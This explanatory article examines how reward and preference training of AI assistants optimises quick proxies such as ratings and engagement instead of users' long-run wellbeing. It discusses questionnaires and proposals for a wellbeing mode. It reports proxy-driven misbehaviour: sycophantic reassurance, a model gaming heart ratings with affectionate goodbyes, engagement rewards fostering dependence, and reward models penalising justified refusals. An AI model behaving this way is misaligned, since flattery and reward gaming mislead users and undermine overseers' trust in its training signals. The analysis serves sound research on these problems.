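# Short-term proxies for long-run wellbeing in reward and preference training

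## How training rewards work, and why long-run wellbeing is missing from them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers people. In much of post-training, the model produces a reply, the reply receives a score, called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score arrives within seconds, or days at most. But people also ask these assistants about relationships, habits and hard decisions, where the effect of advice may take months to show. If a developer wants an assistant to improve people's lives, the *target outcome*, meaning the long-run result that training should improve, is a person's wellbeing after the conversation ends. The developer has to train instead on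 a *proxy*, a quickly measured quantity that stands in for the target outcome.

A hypothetical assistant advises on relationships and habits. One of its users has been seeing somebody who no longer answers messages. Every three or four days, the user asks the assistant whether this person is "just busy". The assistant replies that they probably are, and the user feels better and presses the thumbs-up button. Over three months, the user has 25 conversations of eight replies each and gives 180 of the 200 replies a thumbs-up. The other person still has not written, and the user has neither asked them directly nor moved on.

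Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a similar case to argue that companies should offer at least one mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. They accept that the comforting reply may not be wrong on its own. The harm comes from repeating it over weeks, which can delay an honest look at the situation, and a score for a single reply includes no penalty for that delay.

### From two replies to a reward

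Preference training turns people's choices between replies into a reward. It relies on choices because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The developer has the model write two replies to a user's message and shows both to a rater, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user of the product. Suppose the advice assistant writes in reply A that the other person is probably just busy and there is no need to overthink it. In reply B, it acknowledges that the waiting hurts, mentions that three weeks have now gone by, and asks what the user would want to do if another three went the same way. The rater picks A, and the record of that choice is called a *preference label*.

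Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have commonly kept only which reply was preferred. The label is also only a comparison. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply just has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be bad. In a long conversation, the label normally covers only the reply to the final message, and it is given before anyone involved knows what the user will go on to do.

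Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where a human overseer compared short segments of an agent's behaviour. A segment of a robot's movement usually shows the result of the action, but a model's reply about a romantic interest who has gone silent doesn't show what happens afterward. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used preference training to make OpenAI's GPT-3 follow instructions. They hired 40 contractors, trained the model to imitate answers that people had written, and then collected rankings of the model's own outputs on about 33,000 prompts.

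Raters cannot judge every reply that training produces, so the developer trains a second model to predict their choices. This *reward model* takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a single number, r. The usual way to fit it rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 point for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Lambert shows that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself and does not represent four units of benefit to the user.

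Fitting penalises wrong predictions. For each label, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies and 73 pick A. A gap of 0 gives an average penalty of 0.69. A gap of 3 gives 0.86, because the model is almost certain of A and 27 raters chose B. A gap of 1 gives 0.58, which is about as low as the penalty can go. The fitted gap therefore depends only on how many raters preferred A. Even this is hard to learn across many topics. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reports that reward models often reached at most 60 to 75 per cent accuracy on labels held back from their training.

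The developer then trains the assistant, called the *policy* because it is a rule for choosing replies. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model, since the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what the raters saw. Ideally, the trained policy's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

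Suppose the starting model writes only A and B, equally often. With β at 1, the one-point gap leads the trained assistant to choose A 73 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β at 0.1, it chooses A more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so users would almost never see B, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred it.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to remove the need for a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities. A developer can then train the policy directly on the labels, raising the probability of each preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

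The recipe works very well by its own measure. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values".

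In addition to collecting human labels, companies now write down how they want a model to behave and use AI models to produce and rank replies in line with the text. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Claude generates example conversations from it and ranks possible responses. In September 2026, Anthropic's public entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 still named agreement with the constitution's values as a goal of post-training. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents it as a target for training and evaluation. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

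A written specification can make long-run benefit an explicit criterion, which raters' preferences alone cannot do. The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising replies for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. A grader following such instructions might well rank reply B above reply A. But the grader, human or machine, sees the same text at the same moment as the rater did, and can only predict the benefit. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for the assistant, which can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's full situation or how its reply will be used.

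### Why the outcome does not reach the training loop

Standard training treats a whole reply as one action, gives it one reward and takes no further action on that prompt. Lambert and Calandra identify this arrangement as a contextual bandit. The reward does not account for how the user is doing a week later, so a reply that soothes the user today but sets them back a month scores the same as an equally soothing reply that does no harm.

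A developer could try to add long-run wellbeing to the reward, but would first have to wait to measure it. By the time a three-month result comes in, the company may have replaced the model that wrote the replies, and the user's view may have changed. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces how reinforcement learning came to assume that a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward, although human preferences drift over time. Someone who liked a reply in March can regret by June that they followed it, but the training data will contain only the March label.

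Wellbeing, in the broad sense of how a person's life goes over time, is also noisy to measure and has many causes besides an app. Suppose the company sends users a questionnaire that scores wellbeing from 0 to 10, and differences in work, health, family, sleep and daily mood give the scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If a better version of the assistant would raise the average by 0.2, the company needs about 1,600 people on each version to answer at three months to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If one user in fifty answers, it has to ask nearly 80,000 on each version, and those who answer may differ from those who do not. By comparison, the company can collect thousands of responses from the thumbs-up button within a day.

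Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation changed what the user did or helped with the original problem. Usage-based pricing and retention targets also reward further conversation, even when the person would be better off with less of it. A user who returns every few days with the same question about someone who hasn't replied to them counts as a success on a retention chart.

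Some critics think long-run wellbeing is the wrong thing to train on, because follow-up data are sparse and biased and collecting them at scale could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and propose that companies collect a minimum of data from users who opt in. They add that the current targets, engagement and retention, are no more neutral, because they can also shape people's lives over the long run and nobody audits how. For coding, summarising and similar work, they would keep immediate preference as the objective, since the user can judge the result immediately. Their case is easier to accept for evaluation than for training, because a survey of a few thousand users can compare two versions of an assistant, but training requires identifying which replies to change.

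### One result, 200 replies

Suppose the company does follow up, and after three months the user of the advice assistant reports a bad result, which the company records as −1. Which of the 200 replies should training make less likely? Working out which actions in a long sequence produced a late result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

Suppose two of the replies did the harm. Reply 12 talked the user out of sending a direct question, and reply 90 explained away a clear sign that the other person had lost interest. The other 198 made no difference. The simplest rule divides the −1 evenly, at −0.005 per reply. Replies 12 and 90 then receive 1 per cent of the penalty between them, and the other 99 per cent falls on replies that did no damage, including any good advice the user ignored. Assigning the whole −1 to reply 200, because it came last, would penalise neither of the harmful replies.

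Researchers who train AI agents on long tasks run into the same difficulty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the example of an agent that makes one wrong move at its third step and dozens of correct ones afterwards, all of which receive the same penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) warns that a reward at the end tends to over-credit the last step or under-credit the important decisions before it. *EIBench* (2026) is closer to the case of the advice assistant, since it studies conversations in which a model tries to manage a simulated user's emotions. It also finds that a single final reward does not show which turn helped or hurt. Its simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply, but there is no such running score for a real person's life.

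Averaging over many users would eventually separate the harmful replies from the harmless ones, but it would take a very large number of users. If replies like number 12 account for a tenth of the 0.2-point effect, the difference to detect is 0.02 points. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people, which means about 157,000 users who received such a reply and answered the questionnaire, and as many again who did not receive one. By comparison, the company has 180 thumbs-up from a single user, each attached to a particular reply. This imbalance grows with the *horizon*, the time between a conversation and the measurement of its effect. As Anderson and colleagues put it, feedback grows sparse and noisy, and optimisation gravitates toward whatever signal is dense and available.

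The reward model's score is a proxy for raters' choices, which are themselves a proxy for wellbeing. More labels and a larger reward model bring the score closer to what raters would choose, but they don't bring those choices closer to wellbeing. A reward model that predicted every rater perfectly would still rank "just busy" above the question the user needed to hear.

People often like the replies that help them, since clear and kind answers tend to be both liked and helpful, but training on approval can weaken that link. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for once people optimise it. Before training, a thumbs-up may have been decent evidence of good advice, because most replies that earned one were both warm and sensible. Training then favours whatever earns a thumbs-up,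 and reassurance earns one whether or not the advice is sensible.

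## Stating the outcome: what counts as wellbeing, when, and who decides

A developer can tell whether thumbs-up ratings have stopped tracking good advice only if it has written down what good advice should achieve. "The user's wellbeing" is too vague for that. Two people could read all 25 conversations about the unanswered messages, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether the assistant helped, because one cares how the user felt and the other cares whether the user faced the truth. Philosophers have the same disagreement, and it affects which reply should get the higher score.

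### Three accounts of wellbeing

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divided theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and many philosophers still use that division. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Theories of flourishing, which go back to Aristotle, are close to objective-list theories because they define a good life by how fully a person develops and how well they act.

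A hedonist would judge the reply "they're probably just busy" by adding up how the user feels over the whole period, so the verdict depends on how long the developer measures. Suppose each reassurance brings one good day, worth +2, and then two and a half days of worry at −1 a day, after which the user asks again. Each round totals −0.5. Suppose the franker reply, which asks what the user would do if another three weeks went the same way, leads to ten bad days at −1 a day, and then the matter is over. After two weeks, reassurance is ahead, at −2 against −10, and it stays ahead until week ten. After three months it is behind, at −12.5 against −10.

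For a desire theorist, the value of the comforting reply depends on what the user wants. It helps a user who wants to feel better tonight but hinders one who wants to know where they stand. Many desire theorists count only what a person would want with full information, and someone who knew that the other person had lost interest would probably not want to spend three months waiting. Desire theorists also disagree with hedonists about false comfort, because a user who wrongly believes the relationship is still going may feel fine without having what they want.

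On an objective-list account of wellbeing, the reply does badly almost immediately, even if the user stays cheerful, because it leaves them with a less accurate picture of the relationship and delays the chance of a better one. But if the other person really was busy, the comforting reply was also accurate, so to judge it a grader would need facts that the conversation may not contain.

Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing broadly, as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term. They do not commit to one philosophical account of wellbeing, and use the disagreement among accounts only to argue that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete measure. That is enough for their argument, but a developer has to choose a questionnaire, and each questionnaire fits one account better than the others.

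### What the questionnaires measure

Ed Diener and three colleagues published the Satisfaction with Life Scale in 1985. Swami, Stieger and colleagues (2025), in *Life satisfaction around the world*, call it by far the most widely used measure of life satisfaction. Butler and Kern (2016), in *The PERMA-Profiler*, turned the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory of flourishing into a questionnaire named after the initials of the theory's five domains. The World Health Organization's five-item index, the WHO-5, dates from the 1990s, and WHO (2024) has republished it as an open-access tool. Clinicians and researchers use the PHQ-9 questionnaire to measure symptoms of depression.

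| Questionnaire | Items | Scoring | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Five statements: my life is close to my ideal, its conditions are excellent, I am satisfied with it, I have the important things I want so far, I would change almost nothing | 1 to 7 each, total 5 to 35, with 20 as neutral | None stated |
| PERMA-Profiler | 15 core items, three each on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, plus 8 on overall wellbeing, negative emotion, loneliness and physical health | 0 to 10 each, with a profile across the domains | No fixed period |
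| WHO-5 | Five feelings or states: cheerful, calm, active, rested on waking, interested in daily life | 0 to 5 each, with the total multiplied by four to give 0 to 100 | Last two weeks |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of self-harm | 0 to 3 each, total 0 to 27, with 10 or more suggesting at least moderate symptoms | Last two weeks |

The Satisfaction with Life Scale comes closest to the desire account, since people judge their lives by their own criteria. The response form, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), sets no period, so one person may answer about this month and another about the past decade. Swami and colleagues note that three of the statements concern the present and two the past. Answers to the two about the past can hardly change during a three-month trial, because three good months don't change whether someone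 would live their whole life over the same way. For *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (2025), Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues gave the scale to 4,999 residents of Leipzig twice, six years apart. The average was 27.0 both times, and the statement about living one's life over contributed least to changes in the total. Individual scores did change, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two occasions, but over six years rather than three months.

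People in different countries also mean different things when they call themselves satisfied. Swami and colleagues cite interviews in which German participants focused on basic needs, such as a place to live, while Chinese participants talked about good living conditions, such as a high income. In their data from 56,968 people in 65 nations, the five satisfaction items measured a single thing everywhere, but score levels were only partly comparable across nations, and for three national groups they were not even partly comparable. A company with users in many countries should therefore compare two versions of its assistant within each country and give little weight to differences in scores between countries.

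The PERMA-Profiler fits the flourishing account, and its separate scores could show a trade-off that a single total would hide, such as a user whose positive emotion rises while their relationships get worse. But Butler and Kern call the measure descriptive, not prescriptive, and recommend no ideal profile, so developers get no rule for weighing meaning against positive emotion. As of 2016, they also had not yet tested whether the scores respond to an intervention. One item quoted by EdTech Books measures how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy, so a user who talks to the assistant until three in the morning could score higher on engagement.

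The WHO-5 mostly measures how people feel, and because it covers only the past two weeks, it is the easiest of the three wellbeing measures to change in a short trial. A bad cold or a newborn baby will also change the score, since two of the five items concern energy and sleep. No item concerns other people or decisions, and a user whom the assistant has just soothed may well report feeling calm. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial among working women, treats a change of 10 points on the 100-point scale as clinically relevant, and *A Glimmer of Hope* attributes the same threshold to a review by Topp and colleagues. Individual scores move in steps of four, so a person has to gain 12 points to pass that threshold.

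The PHQ-9 is better suited to detecting harm than benefit. People without depression already score near the bottom and have little room to improve, and as Butler and Kern point out, an absence of symptoms isn't the same as wellbeing. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* reports a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9, which means that either score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. It also reports that the WHO-5 detects 93 per cent of people with depression and correctly clears 83 per cent of those without it. Among 1,000 users of whom 100 are depressed, the WHO-5 would flag 93 of the 100, but also 153 of the other 900. WHO accordingly treats a WHO-5 score below 50 as a reason for further assessment. Because the PHQ-9 includes an item on self-harm, a company that sends it out needs someone ready to respond to the answers.

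The choice between wellbeing scales may matter less than the philosophy suggests. In The Creativity Post's *How Many Ways Can We Measure Well-Being?*, the psychologist Todd Kashdan reports that he and his colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between PERMA and Diener's older model of subjective wellbeing. He concludes that wellbeing is one thing with several facets. But this correlation compares people with one another, and cheerful people also tend to have friends and a sense of purpose. It doesn't show that a reply that makes someone more cheerful will also improve their friendships. Repeated reassurance, for example, could plausibly do the first without the second.

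### Fading gains and moving standards

A pay rise or a new flat lifts someone's mood, but some months later they may feel much as they did before, which psychologists call *adaptation*. Anderson and colleagues cite research on it to warn that an assistant trained for momentary boosts may bring no sustained improvement. Suppose a more soothing version of the advice assistant adds 10 points to a user's WHO-5 score and the gain halves every two weeks. A survey would measure a gain of 5 points at two weeks and 0.2 at twelve weeks. The hurt from a frank reply also fades, so an early survey makes candour look worse than it is.

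*Response shift* is a change in the standard by which people rate themselves. Suppose a user rates their love life 6 out of 10 in March. By June they have met someone who replies reliably, and they now think March deserved a 3. If they give June a 6, their score hasn't changed, although their situation has improved. A user's standard can also fall. If an assistant keeps explaining that slow replies are normal, the user may learn to expect less and become more satisfied with a relationship that hasn't changed. Researchers sometimes ask people in June to rate March again, but knowing how things turned out can distort their memory.

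Randomly assigning users to two versions of the assistant solves part of this problem, because the comparison cancels out shifts that happen to everyone, though not those that only one version causes. Hinz and colleagues found that the statistical structure of people's answers held steady over six years, which suggests that ordinary drift in how people use the scale is small. But the participants had not spent those years with an assistant advising them on what to expect from life, so the finding does not rule out larger shifts among people who do.

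One survey therefore isn't enough. A WHO-5 survey one week after a conversation still covers a week before it, so the earliest survey that covers only the time after the conversation is at two weeks. By about three months, the first relief and disappointment have had time to fade, and a later survey can show whether a gain has lasted. Response shift is a reason to also record facts that don't depend on the user's standards, such as whether they ever asked the direct question. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Long-term Measurements* that language-model researchers should track changes in users' behaviour over time, because cognitive, developmental and socio-affective changes may not show up in a short interaction.

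### A particular decision or a whole life

Anderson and colleagues suggest using the established scales for whole studies, alongside outcomes specific to the decision or behaviour in question. Their examples include lower regret, progress toward a goal, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

The effect of advice on a specific outcome is usually much easier to detect than its effect on general wellbeing, because the advice is a larger part of the outcome's cause. The earlier example needed about 1,600 people on each version of the assistant to detect a small change in general wellbeing. Suppose the company instead asks users whether their question is now settled, and a better version raises the share who say yes from 30 to 40 per cent. About 350 people on each version would give the same 80 per cent chance of detecting that increase.

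Regret is hard to use as a measure because people may regret a sensible decision that turned out badly through bad luck, and they often convince themselves that a poor decision was right. The psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec also argued in the 1990s that people regret their actions more in the short run and their failures to act more in the long run. If that holds here, an assistant that tells people to wait would score better on a regret survey taken after two weeks.

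A different problem with measuring progress on a stated goal is that the goal may be a poor one. If a user wants to get a reply from someone, an assistant that drafts increasingly insistent messages could score well. A user may also drop a goal for good reasons, which a crude measure would record as failure. Whole-life ratings are insensitive, but they can show when someone reached a goal and was no better off.

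### The case for a separate mode

Anderson and colleagues propose a long-term wellbeing mode that would be opt-in and widely accessible. They organise its design around three choices that current training already makes by default.

The paper recommends a long time horizon, with companies judging whole trajectories by delayed outcomes such as clarity and regret. A reward for the user's satisfaction leaves out the interests of people who aren't giving feedback, so the paper would add limits on harm to others, protect a shared basis of fact, and check whether the assistant affirms some groups of users and challenges others.

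*How* refers to the assistant's role. The user would choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it. The paper also discusses which training signals could stand in for the delayed outcomes.

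One objection is that ordinary preference training is the right default, because it produces assistants that most people find usable, while an assistant with views about their long-term good could feel intrusive or moralising. Anderson and colleagues answer that they want to offer an alternative alongside the default, not replace it. This protects people who want help with a spreadsheet but does much less for those with the most to gain, since someone who wants to hear that everything is fine has little reason to switch on a coach. The most serious cases in the paper are press reports of users who stopped sleeping properly or lost touch with reality over days or weeks of conversation, and an opt-in mode would have reached them only if they had thought to choose it. Opt-in also complicates the evidence, because people who choose a coach probably differ from people who don't, so a company can't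 attribute every difference between the groups to the mode.

Critics also call the proposal paternalistic, since someone has to decide what counts as doing well. Its proponents reply that users would choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to leave. They concede that defaults, labels and interface framing can still steer people, and they want those choices audited.

Philosophers disagree about how far others may decide what is good for a person. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good never justifies compelling them, although it is a good reason to argue with them or try to persuade them. A coach that states its doubts once and then accepts the user's decision stays within Mill's limit. Diener's approach to life satisfaction lets individuals choose even the criteria. Martha Nussbaum objects that people who have had little often learn to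 want less, so their contentment is weak evidence that their lives are going well. She defends a list of capabilities that everyone should have, and lets each person choose which to use. Response shift makes her objection a practical problem for developers, because an assistant that lowers people's expectations will look successful on any scale that relies on those expectations.

The reply to the charge of paternalism is incomplete. The user may choose the mode, but the company still chooses the metric that the mode is trained to raise. The reply also leaves open how training should treat an override. If overrides count against a response, the coach will learn to stop challenging people, and if they don't, it may learn to ignore what people tell it. A reasonable compromise is to let the user state the goal, have the developer set limits on harm, and ask the user months later whether they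 endorse how things went.

The remaining objection is that companies can fix this in the product, with modes, prompts and reminders, which are quicker to change and easier to govern than training. Anderson and colleagues answer that if training still rewards short-term approval, these additions will keep working against the model's tendencies, and later optimisation may gradually weaken them. That is plausible, but they offer no experimental evidence. A company could test it by comparing its ordinary model, the same model with written instructions to act as a coach, and a model retrained for long-run outcomes. If the instructed model did as well as the retrained one, and continued to after updates, the case for changing the training would be much weaker.

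### An outcome statement for the advice assistant

The company behind the advice assistant could write down the following before it looks at any proxy.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | Adults who bring the same question about a relationship or habit to the assistant in at least three conversations within a month, and who agree to follow-up |
| Measure | The average WHO-5 score, and the share of users who report that their question is settled and that they don't regret how they settled it |
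| Horizon | Twelve weeks after the conversation that brings the user into the study, with further readings at two weeks and six months |
| Smallest change that matters | A gain of 2 points on the WHO-5, and a gain of 10 percentage points in the share with a settled question |
| Harms that must not rise | The shares of users who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, who feel unable to make everyday decisions without the assistant, or who keep contacting someone who has asked them to stop |

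The population includes users who would never pick a coach, because it is defined by what people do rather than by whether they have chosen a wellbeing mode. The company should also try to reach people who stop using the assistant. In the Leipzig study, the people who did not return averaged 25.9 at the start, compared with 27.0 for those who did.

A new version has to pass on both measures. If only the WHO-5 score rises, users may feel soothed but keep waiting. If only the share of settled questions rises, the assistant may be pushing people into quick break-ups.

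An average gain of 2 points is well below the 10-point threshold for clinical relevance, but the company would see that average if one user in five gained 10 points and the rest stayed the same. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, detecting the 2-point gain would again take about 1,600 people on each version.

"Must not rise" needs a number too, because no trial can rule out every increase. If 10 per cent of users score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and the new version doesn't change that, a trial of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of 3 percentage points. It can't reliably rule out a rise of 1 point, which would mean 10,000 more people with at least moderate symptoms of depression among a million such users.

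## Choosing among signals that arrive quickly

The outcome statement gives the company its first reading two weeks after a conversation, and only from users who answer a survey. Training needs far more data, and needs it much sooner. Experts could rate replies, but their time is scarce. The signals below don't require experts, and all except retention arrive within seconds or days.

| Signal | What the company records | Delay and cost | Use in training | Part of wellbeing it can reflect | Unhelpful behaviour that raises it |
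|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' preferences | Which of two replies a contractor prefers | Hours to days; the company pays for every label | Reward model, or direct training on the labels | Clarity, kindness and any accuracy a reader can check | Length, confidence, agreement |
| User ratings | A thumbs-up or down, heart or star rating on a reply | Seconds; almost free, but few users respond | A model predicts the rating, and its prediction becomes the reward | How the user feels on reading the reply | Reassurance, flattery, affectionate goodbyes |
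| Engagement | Messages per conversation, requests for a new reply, return visits | Minutes for length, up to a month for retention; cheap to log | Each reply gets a label for what the user did next | Whether users find the product worth their time | Leaving questions open, encouraging dependence |
| End-of-session self-report | An answer to "did this help?" | Minutes; cheap to ask, but few users answer | One score for the whole conversation | The user's own view of the benefit | Comfort that lasts until the survey |
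| Simulated user's emotion | A score from a model that plays the user | Seconds to minutes; computing costs only | The final score becomes the reward for the conversation | Mood and trust, as a model imagines them | Praise, validation, giving in to pressure |

### Ratings from contractors and users

The developer decides which replies paid raters compare and what instructions they follow. But contractors have to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call this slow and expensive in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Contractors are also judging replies to someone else's problem, with no relationship at stake. Lambert lists long, confident-sounding replies among the things that score well with reward models without helping people more.

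Users do have something at stake, and Meta has trained a model on their reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1 per cent of replies receive one. They collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to predict from the conversation whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

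In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the lower weight and by 28 per cent at the higher one. From a base of one heart per thousand replies, a 28 per cent rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. When the team pushed the heart reward too far, the model kept ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often add a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so a fond goodbye is an easy way to get one.

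The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to refusals, including justified ones, and filtering the training data barely helped. A user who wants the advice assistant's help writing a tenth message to someone who has asked them to stop is unlikely to give a heart to a refusal. Rewarding approval can also push a model to endorse false beliefs, as in the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Lambert cites as an example of extreme sycophancy.

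Han and colleagues did compare the signal with a later outcome, but that outcome was whether people were still active on the chatbot, which isn't the same as doing well. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. But the 28 per cent rise in hearts was only about 0.03 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise that small would increase the odds by about 0.02 per cent.

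### Engagement as a reward

Irvine and colleagues worked at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They labelled a reply as good if the user kept talking, or if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. They trained small reward models to predict these labels, using data from a set of 50 million partial conversations. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model called GPT-J, then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The team left training the chatbot itself on the reward for a later step.

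Each reward model was tested for 30 days on a separate group of new users, and the results were compared with those of a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

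The label that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so conversation length was a weak guide even to another measure of engagement. It also depends on factors unrelated to the quality of a reply, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by about 3 per cent. The team treated engagement and entertainment as the goal of a social chatbot and did not measure users' wellbeing. The study therefore shows that engagement labels can change behaviour on a large scale, but not whether users benefited.

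Star ratings worked less well. Users gave the top mark of four stars 84 per cent of the time, and a reward model that predicted four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.5. A model that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8 per cent. When almost everyone gives the top mark, most of the useful information is in the few bad ratings.

Retention is harder to turn into a reward because whether a person comes back depends on much more than one reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023) proposes running a randomised test between two versions and treating the one with the better business result as preferred. This averages out differences between people, but each experiment yields only one comparison.

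Another option is to look for behaviour within a session that precedes a user's return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest, 2026) examines which actions preceded a lasting increase in use among people who rarely used the site. Clicking on many items looked like a good sign at first, but became a bad sign after adjusting for how much each person had seen. Saving items and exploring a topic in depth remained good signs. A chat company that counts thumbs-up per user could be misled in the same way, because someone who talks for three hours has more replies to rate. Pinterest's target was continued use, so its results can't show which actions go with a better life.

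### Why more use can mean less benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that engagement can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has finished a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

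Their model describes someone looking through a feed of posts or videos. One part of the person is impulsive and reacts to the item just seen. The other is reflective and judges whether the visit is worth the time, and the model counts only this part's preferences as the person's real interests. While the reflective part is interested, each item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive part may still keep the person there, with probability p for each further item. The expected net benefit S and the expected session length T are:

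S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

On average, a person views 1/(1 − q) items they came for and p/(1 − p) items they would rather have skipped. Each item they came for adds v to their benefit, and every item of either kind subtracts W. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.75 and p is 0. The average session is four items long and gives a benefit of 4. If the company held the person's real interest for longer, raising q to 0.83, the average session would grow to six items and the benefit would rise to 6. If it instead made the feed harder to put down, raising p to 0.67, the average session would also grow to six items, but the benefit would fall to 2. The company would record sessions 50 per cent longer in both cases.

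If p rises to 0.8, sessions reach eight items and the benefit falls to zero. Above 0.8, the reflective part decides not to visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing a company can change, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no net benefit. A company that kept raising p would therefore see steady growth until its users suddenly quit.

Longer sessions can also come from content that takes more time to give people what they came for. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. An assistant could do the same by spreading one decision about a relationship over ten conversations. But the authors also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if nothing on offer is very hard to put down and all of it has roughly equal value. Those conditions may well hold for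 a tool that checks spreadsheets, but they fit repeated reassurance poorly.

The model covers only some of what can go wrong with an assistant, because it assumes that the reflective part of the user knows what a visit is worth. The user with the unanswered messages may have no trouble with self-control and still wrongly conclude, even on reflection, that the conversations are helping, because the assistant's replies have given them too hopeful a picture.

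### Asking users whether it helped

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies also survey users to find out when engagement is trustworthy. If changes that lengthen sessions also lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on engagement. In their model, if satisfaction within a single version of the product rises with session length up to a point and then falls, people value the content but find it hard to stop.

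Another suggestion is to ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. The difference is useful for diagnosis but is a bad target, because a person who never opens the app has no unwanted time.

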